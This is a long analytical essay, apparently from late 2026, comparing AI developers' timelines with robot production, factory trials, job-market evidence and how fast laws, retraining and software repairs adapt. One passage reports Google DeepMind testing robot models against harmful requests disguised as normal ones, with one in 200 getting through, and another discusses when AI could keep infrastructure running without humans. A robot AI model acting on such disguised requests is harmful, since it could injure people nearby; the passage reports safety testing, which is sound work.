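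Other companies' plans are smaller. Figure, a Californian start-up, said in March 2025 that its first production line could make up to 12,000 humanoids a year. 1X, which makes a home robot called NEO, agreed in December 2025 to supply up to 10,000 robots between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, an average of at most 2,000 a year.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, debate how soon AI could keep itself running without people. Cotra thinks manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but agrees with Lee that the robots are "not very useful right now".

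| Said | Claim | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, Musk | High production of Optimus for other companies | 2026 | Missed; first deliveries expected around the end of 2027 |
| March 2025, Musk | About 5,000 Optimus robots | 2025 | No production-quality robots until 2026 |
| June 2025, Altman | Robots that do real-world tasks | 2027 | Open; already true on a loose reading |
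| December 2025, 1X | Up to 10,000 robots for EQT's companies | 2030 | Open |
| June 2026, Anthropic | Robotics quickly follows self-improving AI | No date | Cannot yet be judged |
| December 2026, Musk | Large-scale production of Optimus | Late 2027 | Open; output undisclosed |

### The factory trial

A trial in two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany, is better evidence than any of these targets. It used Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced on 10 November. The model turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. A second model kept track of the steps while the new one moved the arms and hands.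 The robot worked without a human operator and succeeded 96% of the time.

The trial took place on working production lines, which makes it stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration. According to 凤凰网, Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had markedly improved the robot's performance, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. But Google DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, how long the task took or whether the robot kept up with the line. The trial also covered only one job, with rigid parts that don't tear or spill.

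If the 96% applied to each bracket, and one failure didn't make another more likely, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be

0.96^50 ≈ 0.13

or 13%. To get through 50 brackets without a mistake nine times out of ten, the robot would need a success rate of 99.8% per bracket. Over a shift of 1,000 brackets, 96% means 40 failures, or one every 12 minutes in an eight-hour day, while 99.8% means about two.

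The effect of those failures depends on what goes wrong. A robot that detects it has dropped a bracket and picks up another loses a few seconds, but one that puts the wrong bracket in the container could hold up the whole line. The 96% might also refer to complete containers, which would make it a much better result.

Robots can be very reliable at narrow tasks. The research system RL-100, which learns from human demonstrations and then by trial and error, completed all 1,000 of its test runs across eight tasks. It also ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing. A system with no failures in 1,000 independent runs probably has a true failure rate below 0.3%, which would give it at least an 86% chance of 50 successes in a row. It is harder to achieve that reliability across hundreds of tasks, including ones the robot has never practised.

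Google DeepMind's other results show how uneven robots' abilities still are. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time (up from 0% for the previous model), moved hanging cups to a table 75% of the time (up from 29%), and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time (up from 0%). The improvement is large, but a robot that fails at sweeping about half the time is still too unreliable for most people to want as a cleaner.

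### Language models as robot controllers

Anthropic found that general-purpose language models, the kind people use for writing and programming, mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly. They can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the robot. None of the best models could control a humanoid without such a controller.

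Speed is another limitation. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, points out that language models pause between commands because they process information slowly and internet connections add delay. It predicts that engineers will probably solve this. Until they do, a two-second pause is harmless when a robot is sorting brackets, but it can be dangerous when the robot has just knocked over a pan of hot oil.

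### Why physical work has lagged

Language models learned from an enormous amount of text people had already written. Nobody had made a comparable record of how people use their hands, so companies have to create one. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges for humanoids explains that a person remotely guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns from the recordings. Google DeepMind combines this method with videos and simulations, according to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*, but robots still can't perform a wide range of complex tasks without training for them specifically.

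易 reported that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will mainly practise. A factory making 10,000 a year would need one or two years just to build them.

Touch is harder to record than movement. In July, an earlier Google DeepMind model using the same robot hand succeeded at unscrewing light bulbs 92% of the time but at screwing them in only 36%, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. People line up the thread partly by feel, which may explain the difference. The robot succeeded at tying a rubbish bag 44% of the time and at handling a ziplock bag 40%. Hands are also the hardest part of Optimus to build, because they need custom gears and have to survive long use.

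Safety matters more for a robot than for a chatbot because a heavy machine can injure people. Lee points out that a humanoid can lose its balance and fall on someone. Robots also work in places where their developers haven't tested them. Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, said this involves "a lot of uncertainty," according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*.

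People may also try to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. In November, Google DeepMind tested its models against harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for an earlier robotics model. However, one request in 200 still got through, and a different model moved the robot's arms at Mercedes.

Manufacturing adds its own delays. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and a shortage of any one can hold up production. The robots must also be durable. Lee describes one that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. Such a robot would not pay for itself, however good its software. Optimus also has to compete with simpler, stationary machines that cost less and can do 90% of the job if somebody puts a box of parts next to them.

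A robot that functions properly can still create more work than it saves. Care homes in Japan that tried robots found that staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients. Most stopped using them within days, according to a Samuel Greengard article quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*.

### The sceptics and the reply

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, told Greengard that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". If he is right, rapid progress in chatbots is little evidence about robots. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, the interviewer summarises another of Brooks's arguments, that human hands rely on a very rich sense of touch and engineers don't yet have sensors that could record those signals for a robot to learn from. More videos of people working would not supply this data, because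 a video doesn't show how hard someone is pressing.

Robots have already done some tasks that seemed to need touch. The designer of the humanoid challenges expected that robots would have to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, and the designer admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" such robots. This weakens Brooks's argument but doesn't defeat it, because the robots needed many demonstrations of each task, and a plumber or nurse does thousands of different tasks.

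Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, and the toolbox result supports her. Google DeepMind presumably tested both models on the same kind of robot, so the rise in the success rate from 0% to 93% suggests that the body was already able to close the lid. If most tasks are like this, a software update could make existing robots much more useful, and robots could improve almost as suddenly as chatbots did. Tesla's trouble with its robots' hands is evidence for Lee's view.

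Lee also warns against assuming that the last few mistakes will disappear quickly. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's self-driving car software handled 99% of situations correctly, and it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo's cars now work, but building enough of them to replace most taxis will still take years.

AI could shorten this process by helping to design robots and run the factories. Factories depend on knowledge that workers have never written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from jamming. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating factory work would be so profitable. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, cheap robot labour could then raise physical production quickly enough to give the leading country a decisive economic and military advantage.

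Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that most accounts of very fast progress in robotics never specify what the AI would have to solve. Some of the steps don't depend much on intelligence. If a new hand takes four months to design and eight months to test for wear and prepare for production, designing it ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to 8.4. AI could also reduce the testing by predicting which parts will fail, but buyers would still want to see that a hand had held up over time.

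Cotra and Lee each forecast when AI could maintain and expand its power stations, mines and chip factories if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median forecast is 50 years. Robots could be very useful in warehouses and kitchens long before AI reaches that milestone.

### From thousands of robots to millions

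Suppose the world made 10,000 humanoids in 2026, which is within Cotra's range, and doubled production every year. Reaching a million a year would take

log₂(1,000,000 / 10,000) = log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years

which means the middle of 2033. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities people expect of a human to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Yearly doubling gives a similar answer, with the total passing 100 million in the 14th year of production if none of the robots wear out.

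| Yearly growth in production | Time from 10,000 to a million a year | Total passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 6.6 years | 2039 |
| Triples | 4.2 years | 2035 |
| Quadruples | 3.3 years | 2033 |

Musk's targets require much faster growth. If Tesla went from making 1,000 robots a week at the start of 2027 to 20,000 a week at the end, its production would double about every 12 weeks.

Tesla delivered 486,500 cars in the third quarter of 2026, so a million robots a year is not an absurd number for the company. But car makers have had a century to settle the design of cars and build up suppliers, while Tesla is still changing both its robot and the manufacturing process. A company also has little reason to double production of a machine that customers don't yet find useful.

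### How far robot dates should trail office dates

Altman's 2025 essay had robots arriving only a year after AI that can produce new insights. A gap that short is plausible for the first useful robots, since one is already sorting brackets in a trial. Wide use will take longer because every robot has to be manufactured, whereas an office can give AI to thousands of staff over the internet.

If AI able to do most office work appeared at the end of 2027, it would be in wide use at the end of 2030, based on the middle of Amodei's range for its spread. If wide use of robots means 100 million of them, they would reach that number about four years later if production tripled every year, or about eight years later if it doubled. A gap of four to eight years between wide use of office AI and wide use of robots is therefore a reasonable starting point.

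Readers who expect AI to transform manufacturing could assume that production quadruples, which would shorten the gap to two or three years. Those who find Lee more convincing would add the time needed to build a robot that can work for months without repair, because the doubling is unlikely to continue for long without one.

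## Estimating how fast new capabilities change work

Office AI can spread without new factories, but it changes jobs only once employers have worked out how to use it. Estimates of how long that takes range from about a year to several decades, a much wider spread than in developers' timelines for the technology itself.

### What the developers predict for jobs

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Kahn reported that Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. That is a far larger claim because it includes experienced staff, but Kahn was paraphrasing and may have omitted "entry-level".

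By June 2026, Amodei was calling significant and lasting job losses from AI "a decent possibility" and giving no date. He said he warns about jobs to give governments and companies the best chance to respond, so he would presumably be glad if these predictions turned out to be wrong.

Altman's forecast is vaguer. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very distant future". This is a claim about what is possible, and about tasks rather than jobs. Suppose AI did 35% of the work in every job at a company. For the same output, the company would need 35% fewer staff hours. If lower prices brought in 54% more business, it would need about as many hours as before, because 65% of 1.54 is about 1. Altman's forecast could therefore come true without any overall loss of jobs.

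In radiology, growing demand has offset the work taken over by AI. Radiologists adopted AI enthusiastically, and there are more of them now than about a decade ago, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted they would be more or less extinct in five years.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, attributes the disagreement about jobs to several hard-to-predict factors, including how fast AI improves, how fast it spreads and how well firms and workers adapt. It places Amodei and Altman among "the alarmed", who expect AI to do many tasks reliably within five to ten years and doubt that new jobs will appear fast enough. It places the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among "the patient".

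### From a capability to a changed job

Before a new capability can change employment, somebody usually has to turn it into a reliable product, employers have to buy it, and managers have to reorganise work around it.

Reliability has improved much more slowly than ability. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan reported his team's tests of models that three leading developers had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent completes the same 70% of tasks every time, an employer can hand those tasks over, but if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time, somebody has to check everything it does.

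A programmer can buy an AI product in a few minutes, but a hospital that has to check how it handles patient records will take much longer.

Reorganising work is the slowest step. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing the result and taking responsibility for it. The paper cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if writing code made up about a quarter of the work. Even instant coding would then raise output by only 36%.

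Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI won't shrink the other two parts. Once AI can make a decision well, every company can have it made cheaply, so people move on to harder decisions. This is the most doubtful step in their argument, because people may not stay better than AI at those harder decisions. AI has also started to do some of the delivery work, such as reviewing code for bugs.

Companies usually adjust employment through hiring first. Layoffs are expensive and cost companies the knowledge that staff need to use AI well, while a company that stops replacing people who leave will shrink within a few years anyway.

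But employers don't always wait for the earlier steps. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large job cuts "in anticipation of" AI and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. A developer's forecast can therefore reduce hiring even if it is wrong, as long as enough executives believe it.

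Some executives also blame AI for cuts that they would have made anyway. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, more than a year after the state introduced the box, one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons to leave the box empty, but the number is very small compared with the layoffs that headlines attribute to AI.

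### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's economic effects would take decades. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, so they were predicting a very large but slow change.

Electricity is their main example. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove every machine through gears and belts. When electricity became available, owners tried to replace the engine and keep everything else, which gained them little. The large gains came from taking power to each machine and rearranging the factory around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan says these changes took 40 years to develop.

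Faster, Please!, a newsletter on technology and growth, quotes the economic historian Paul David on the same delay. Edison's first power stations opened in 1881, but electric lighting and motors did not reach 50% of their potential use until the 1920s. David attributed the delay largely to the cost of replacing factories that still worked.

Factories were slow to adopt electricity even though it was useful. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, found that manufacturers who electrified increased output and productivity compared with those who did not. Average wages rose, but so did the extra pay for skill, and workers' share of income fell. The study attributes the delays partly to power transmission and financial markets, which had to develop first.

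Steam was even slower. According to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whom the IMF (2025) cites, its gains came only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's improved engine.

Narayanan and Kapoor most recently made the argument on 10 November 2026, when they and a colleague announced a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. If AI designs drugs much faster, for example, patients will still wait for clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and his colleagues want researchers to ask how to shorten the trials instead of treating the delay as fixed.

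In 2025 they rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly accelerates, but they now take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. Narayanan said in July that the comparison with past technologies holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### The case for a faster spread

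*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, disputes that essay's claim that it does not understate AI's impact. The comparison with factory electrification is easiest to challenge on installation. Factory owners had to scrap machinery that still worked, and they needed power lines and loans that were often unavailable. A company can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon, keep its existing computers and cancel the next month.

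AI may also be able to help with the reorganisation. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can do some of this work itself, such as writing the software that connects it to a company's old records and drafting new procedures for staff. New companies can avoid having to reorganise by building around AI from the start. Amodei points to teams of only a few people whose businesses bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. If companies like these take customers from slower rivals, work could change quickly even if most established firms hardly change.

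Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that someone still has to decide what AI should do and take responsibility when it goes wrong, and that this is harder than installing it. They think societies can choose to keep humans in that role.

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue alone was running at more than twice the combined rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. But revenue measures purchases rather than changes in work, and it can rise quickly if a few groups, such as programmers, use AI very heavily while everyone else works much as before.

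The 40 years that factories needed works better as a slow case than as a best guess, because two of the main causes of that delay hardly apply to software. One year looks too short for most workplaces. Software companies have the best tools and face few regulations, yet Narayanan says even they have not really begun to reorganise.

### Any use and deep use

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites studies finding that close to half of American workers had used AI for their jobs within about three years of ChatGPT's release. This figure isn't directly comparable with those showing much slower adoption of electricity, because it may count a worker who asks a chatbot to polish one email. An equivalent measure for electricity would count a factory that had electric lamps but still ran its machines with a steam engine.

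The Banque de France asked some 7,000 French firms more detailed questions between February and April 2026. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, counting those that were only experimenting. The share ranged from 64% of the smallest firms to 83% of those with 1,000 or more employees. Users applied it mainly in support functions, and 31% of them, or about 21% of all firms, had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment.

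More than 80% of the 1,260 social scientists in an Anthropic survey had tried chatbots in their research by early 2026, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026).

Ravi Kumar, who runs the technology services company Cognizant, told Kahn in January that most businesses had not yet restructured or retrained their staff to benefit from AI. Cognizant sells help with this, so Kumar has a reason to stress the problem, but the French figures support his claim.

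### What has happened to employment

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its data to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with or do, then compared employment across groups and ages.

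Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would have gone from 100 to 110 instead of to 89, and the shortfall is

1 − 89/110 ≈ 19%

The shortfall for young workers was 15% in July 2025, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment fell where people mostly use AI to automate tasks and was flat or rising where they use it to support their own work.

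Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap persists when they exclude technology firms or computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so higher borrowing costs are an unlikely explanation.

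Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 3% a year. Even if AI caused all of that decline, it is much slower than Amodei warned. At that rate, employment would be 22% below its 2022 level in May 2030. To be down by half by then, it would have to fall by almost 14% a year from June 2026 onwards.

Amodei's warning could still come true without mass layoffs. Nobody stays in the 22-to-25 age group for more than four years, so if employers halved their hiring of people that age and kept it there, the number employed would fall by about half within four years.

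Evidence from other countries is mixed:

- **France.** The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Insee (2026), the national statistics office, found falling employment in computer programming even though the sector's output was growing.
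- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.
- **Ireland.** A government report found that AI had affected hiring and entry into work more than existing jobs, according to Gizmodo.
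- **Euro area.** The Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. Successful firms may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

The Canadian result is a useful check on the American one. If youth hiring is falling everywhere, a weak economy could explain much of the decline, and only the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs is evidence about AI. Employment growth can also hide an effect of AI. Software engineering employment in the United States is still growing, but Federal Reserve economists estimate that it is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

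### Academic mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians had much less warning. In February 2026, Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted him, compared AI to an early-career graduate student, and warned that this could change quickly. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture came three months later. By 6 October, OpenAI had released solutions to more than 700 other open problems.

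Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. In the survey, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Almost all of them answered before the October release.

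The informal survey spread through department email lists and word of mouth, and people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey also didn't measure how far the probability had fallen, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone about to leave.

Mathematics changed quickly because AI developers could solve problems themselves and publish the answers, without selling universities a product or waiting for departments to reorganise. Few other professions are as easy for developers to change from outside. Lawyers and accountants, for example, have clients and are legally responsible for their work.

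So far the survey shows changes in mathematicians' plans, but it doesn't show that universities have cut any posts. One respondent feared that administrators would choose $2,000 of AI use over a $40,000-a-year postdoc. Another found it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise because keeping up with AI would take more of them.

Some respondents were more concerned about how beginners would learn. One described a first paper that grew out of simple but tedious calculations for an older student. AI could now do those calculations easily. Economists face the same problem. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what 35 people did when he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Many former colleagues disagreed. Furman considers it a separate and more important question whether AI should replace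 these staff, since junior economists learn by doing that work.

### Adding diffusion to a stated date

A reader can estimate when work will change by adding diffusion times of one, five and twenty years to a developer's date for powerful AI, then comparing the results. One and five years are the ends of Amodei's own range for AI's spread into office jobs. Twenty years reflects Narayanan's view that people will have fundamentally reorganised work a couple of decades from now. For the starting date, Amodei estimated in June 2026 that powerful AI would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Todd's correction for company leaders' optimism moves the later date to mid-2032.

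| Powerful AI exists | Office work changes after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2047 |
| Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2048 |
| Mid-2032 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2037 | Mid-2052 |

Changing the assumed date of the capability shifts the estimate of when office work will change by up to five years, while changing the assumed diffusion time shifts it by up to 19 years. Whether Narayanan is right about diffusion therefore matters much more to the estimate than whether Amodei is off by a year or two.

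Adding probabilities makes the range more useful. Suppose a reader thinks powerful AI is equally likely to arrive in mid-2028 or mid-2032, and gives a 20% chance that it takes one year to spread, a 50% chance that it takes five and a 30% chance that it takes 20. Office work then changes by mid-2033 in three cases: AI arrives in mid-2028 and takes one year to spread (10%), arrives in mid-2028 and takes five years (25%), or arrives in mid-2032 and takes one year (10%). The total probability is 45%.

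This calculation treats the two delays as independent, which they probably aren't. If powerful AI arrives late, companies will have had more years to reorganise around weaker models, and the rest of the change should take less time. Whenever it arrives, some of that reorganisation may already have happened, which would make every date in the table too late.

The table also covers office work as a whole, but some groups will feel the effects much sooner. Employers were already hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations by 2026, so a student choosing a first career should plan for an earlier date than a government redesigning its pension system.

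## Comparing the timelines with how fast institutions adapt

Even if AI takes five years to spread through offices, some responses to it will take longer. So whether a date is too soon depends on which response people need to finish by then.

### The adaptation cycle

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation as a cycle of three steps. People first identify a risk and work out how AI could cause the harm. They then find and compare possible responses. Finally, they carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. Some of the risk usually remains, so they return to the first step.

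Adaptation in this sense means reducing the harm from AI systems that people can already use. Stopping a company from building or releasing a dangerous model is a separate approach that gets harder as costs fall and more companies can build such models. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

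One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving access to its computers. The company could hide its employees' contact details to make the attack harder to attempt. It could train staff to recognise the emails, so that fewer attacks succeed. It could also keep false documents among the real ones, so that a successful thief learns less. Hiding the contact details might take a day, while training everyone could take months.

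Societies often get stuck at the third step. They took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues explain that the people who need to act may not know about the risk, their organisations may lack money or skills, and some responses require several countries to cooperate. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can complete the cycle well.

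It can be hard to tell when a society has finished adapting. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes a tension between coping, which preserves the existing system, and adapting, which may mean changing it. If a town's main employer replaces its office staff with AI, unemployment benefits help the town cope within weeks. The town has adapted only once the laid-off staff have other work, which takes much longer.

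### Acting too early or too late

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is new and hard to manage once they are obvious. Amodei writes that AI policy faced this problem in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic feared that detailed laws would impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers, so it supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could use that information to write stricter rules. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules and worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

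Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer light rules, so this account isn't neutral, but early rules do go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of rules that cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, and such a threshold doesn't count that power.

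### Calculating the margin

A simple subtraction shows whether a response will be ready in time:

margin = (lead time + diffusion time) − adaptation time

Suppose a capability is due in 18 months and will take another 24 months to spread. If the response takes 36 months, the margin is 6 months. If it takes 60 months, the margin is −18 months, meaning the capability is in wide use for a year and a half before the response is in place.

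The diffusion time depends on the harm. It could be years for mass job losses, but it is close to zero for an attack on a power grid once criminals can get a capable model, because one criminal with the model can carry out the attack.

The formula also assumes that people start responding today. If they wait until the capability is in wide use, they will have used up the lead time and the diffusion time. The margin is then negative and as large as the full adaptation time, even if the capability arrived decades later than its developers predicted.

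### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the law should be fully effective on 2 August 2028. That is 87 months after the proposal, and more than half of that time comes after the EU agreed on the text.

Late technical standards caused much of the delay. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them for high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring and in medical devices. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the EU responded by postponing the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval at the end of June 2026. The first standard did not appear until October. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen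 Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement only gave the EU more time and left the law's excessive demands in place.

Some parts of the law took effect sooner. The first bans applied less than four years after the 2021 proposal. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, so the EU added one during the negotiations. Its rules took effect in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT came out, and enforcement started a year later.

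American states have been much quicker. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026, though the process took 23 months if counted from the introduction of a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, after 22 months. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic was supporting by early 2026, takes effect at the same time, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its audits of developers don't begin until 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

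The state laws are faster partly because they do less. They mainly make developers publish safety plans and report incidents, which helps with the first step of the adaptation cycle. The EU's law also restricts how companies may use AI, so regulators and businesses have far more to prepare.

### How long new medicines and retraining take

A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, according to Amodei. He mainly worries that this will delay the benefits of AI, because a large number of promising drugs could overload the system. If somebody used AI to create a new disease, the usual process could also delay a treatment that patients needed much sooner.

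The best evidence on how quickly workers adapt predates the current wave of AI. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) reviewed about 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people. On average, the programmes had almost no effect on employment in the first year after completion, but training showed larger benefits after two or three years. The courses themselves can take up to a year, so about three years is a reasonable estimate of how long workers need to adapt.

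Whole regions can take much longer to adapt. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the surge in Chinese imports to the United States levelled off around 2010, but employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues cite this episode as a possible example of faster change making a transition more costly. If they are right, rapid AI progress would shorten the lead time and also lengthen the time needed to adapt.

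Workers also differ in how easily they could change jobs. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) rated occupations on workers' capacity to adapt, using their savings, age, transferable skills and local job opportunities. Most people in the jobs most exposed to AI had above-average capacity. About six million workers, many of them in clerical jobs, had both high exposure and low capacity. The ratings show who would struggle most, but not how long anyone would need to adapt.

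### How long software repairs take

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find security flaws before attackers had a similar model. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Security then depended on how fast people could check and repair flaws, rather than how fast they could find them.

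The problem was worst in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that figure presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

By November the backlog was much larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

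These figures make the response look slower than it was. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that they leave out all repairs by partners such as Microsoft and Cisco to their own products. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and some of the findings are duplicates or mistakes. But there were about 800 new findings for every recorded fix, and undercounting is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

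The time needed to clear a backlog is

backlog / (fixes per month − new findings per month)

which gives a finish date only if people fix flaws faster than AI finds them. At the recorded rates, the backlog grows by about 6,000 a month. Adding volunteers is difficult too. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid people do most of the security repairs for JavaScript, the web's main programming language. A team that coordinates this work for many projects stopped for three weeks in the autumn to rest. It still published a record number of flaws that September, although it had closed on the 17th.

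### The margins for three stated dates

The table compares these adaptation times with the lead times to three dates, measured from early December 2026. Amodei's window for powerful AI was 7 to 19 months away, OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher was 15 months away, and Hassabis's central date for AGI, taken as the middle of 2030, was 43 months away. All figures in the table are in months, and each response is assumed to start from nothing in December 2026.

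| Response | Adaptation time | Diffusion time | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | March 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law, at California's speed | 12 | 0 | −5 to +7 | +3 | +31 |
| Disclosure law, at New York's speed | 22 | 0 | −15 to −3 | −7 | +21 |
| Retraining, if AI spreads in 1 year | 36 | 12 | −17 to −5 | −9 | +19 |
| Retraining, if AI spreads in 5 years | 36 | 60 | +31 to +43 | +39 | +67 |
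| Broad law at the EU's speed, 1 year | 87 | 12 | −68 to −56 | −60 | −32 |
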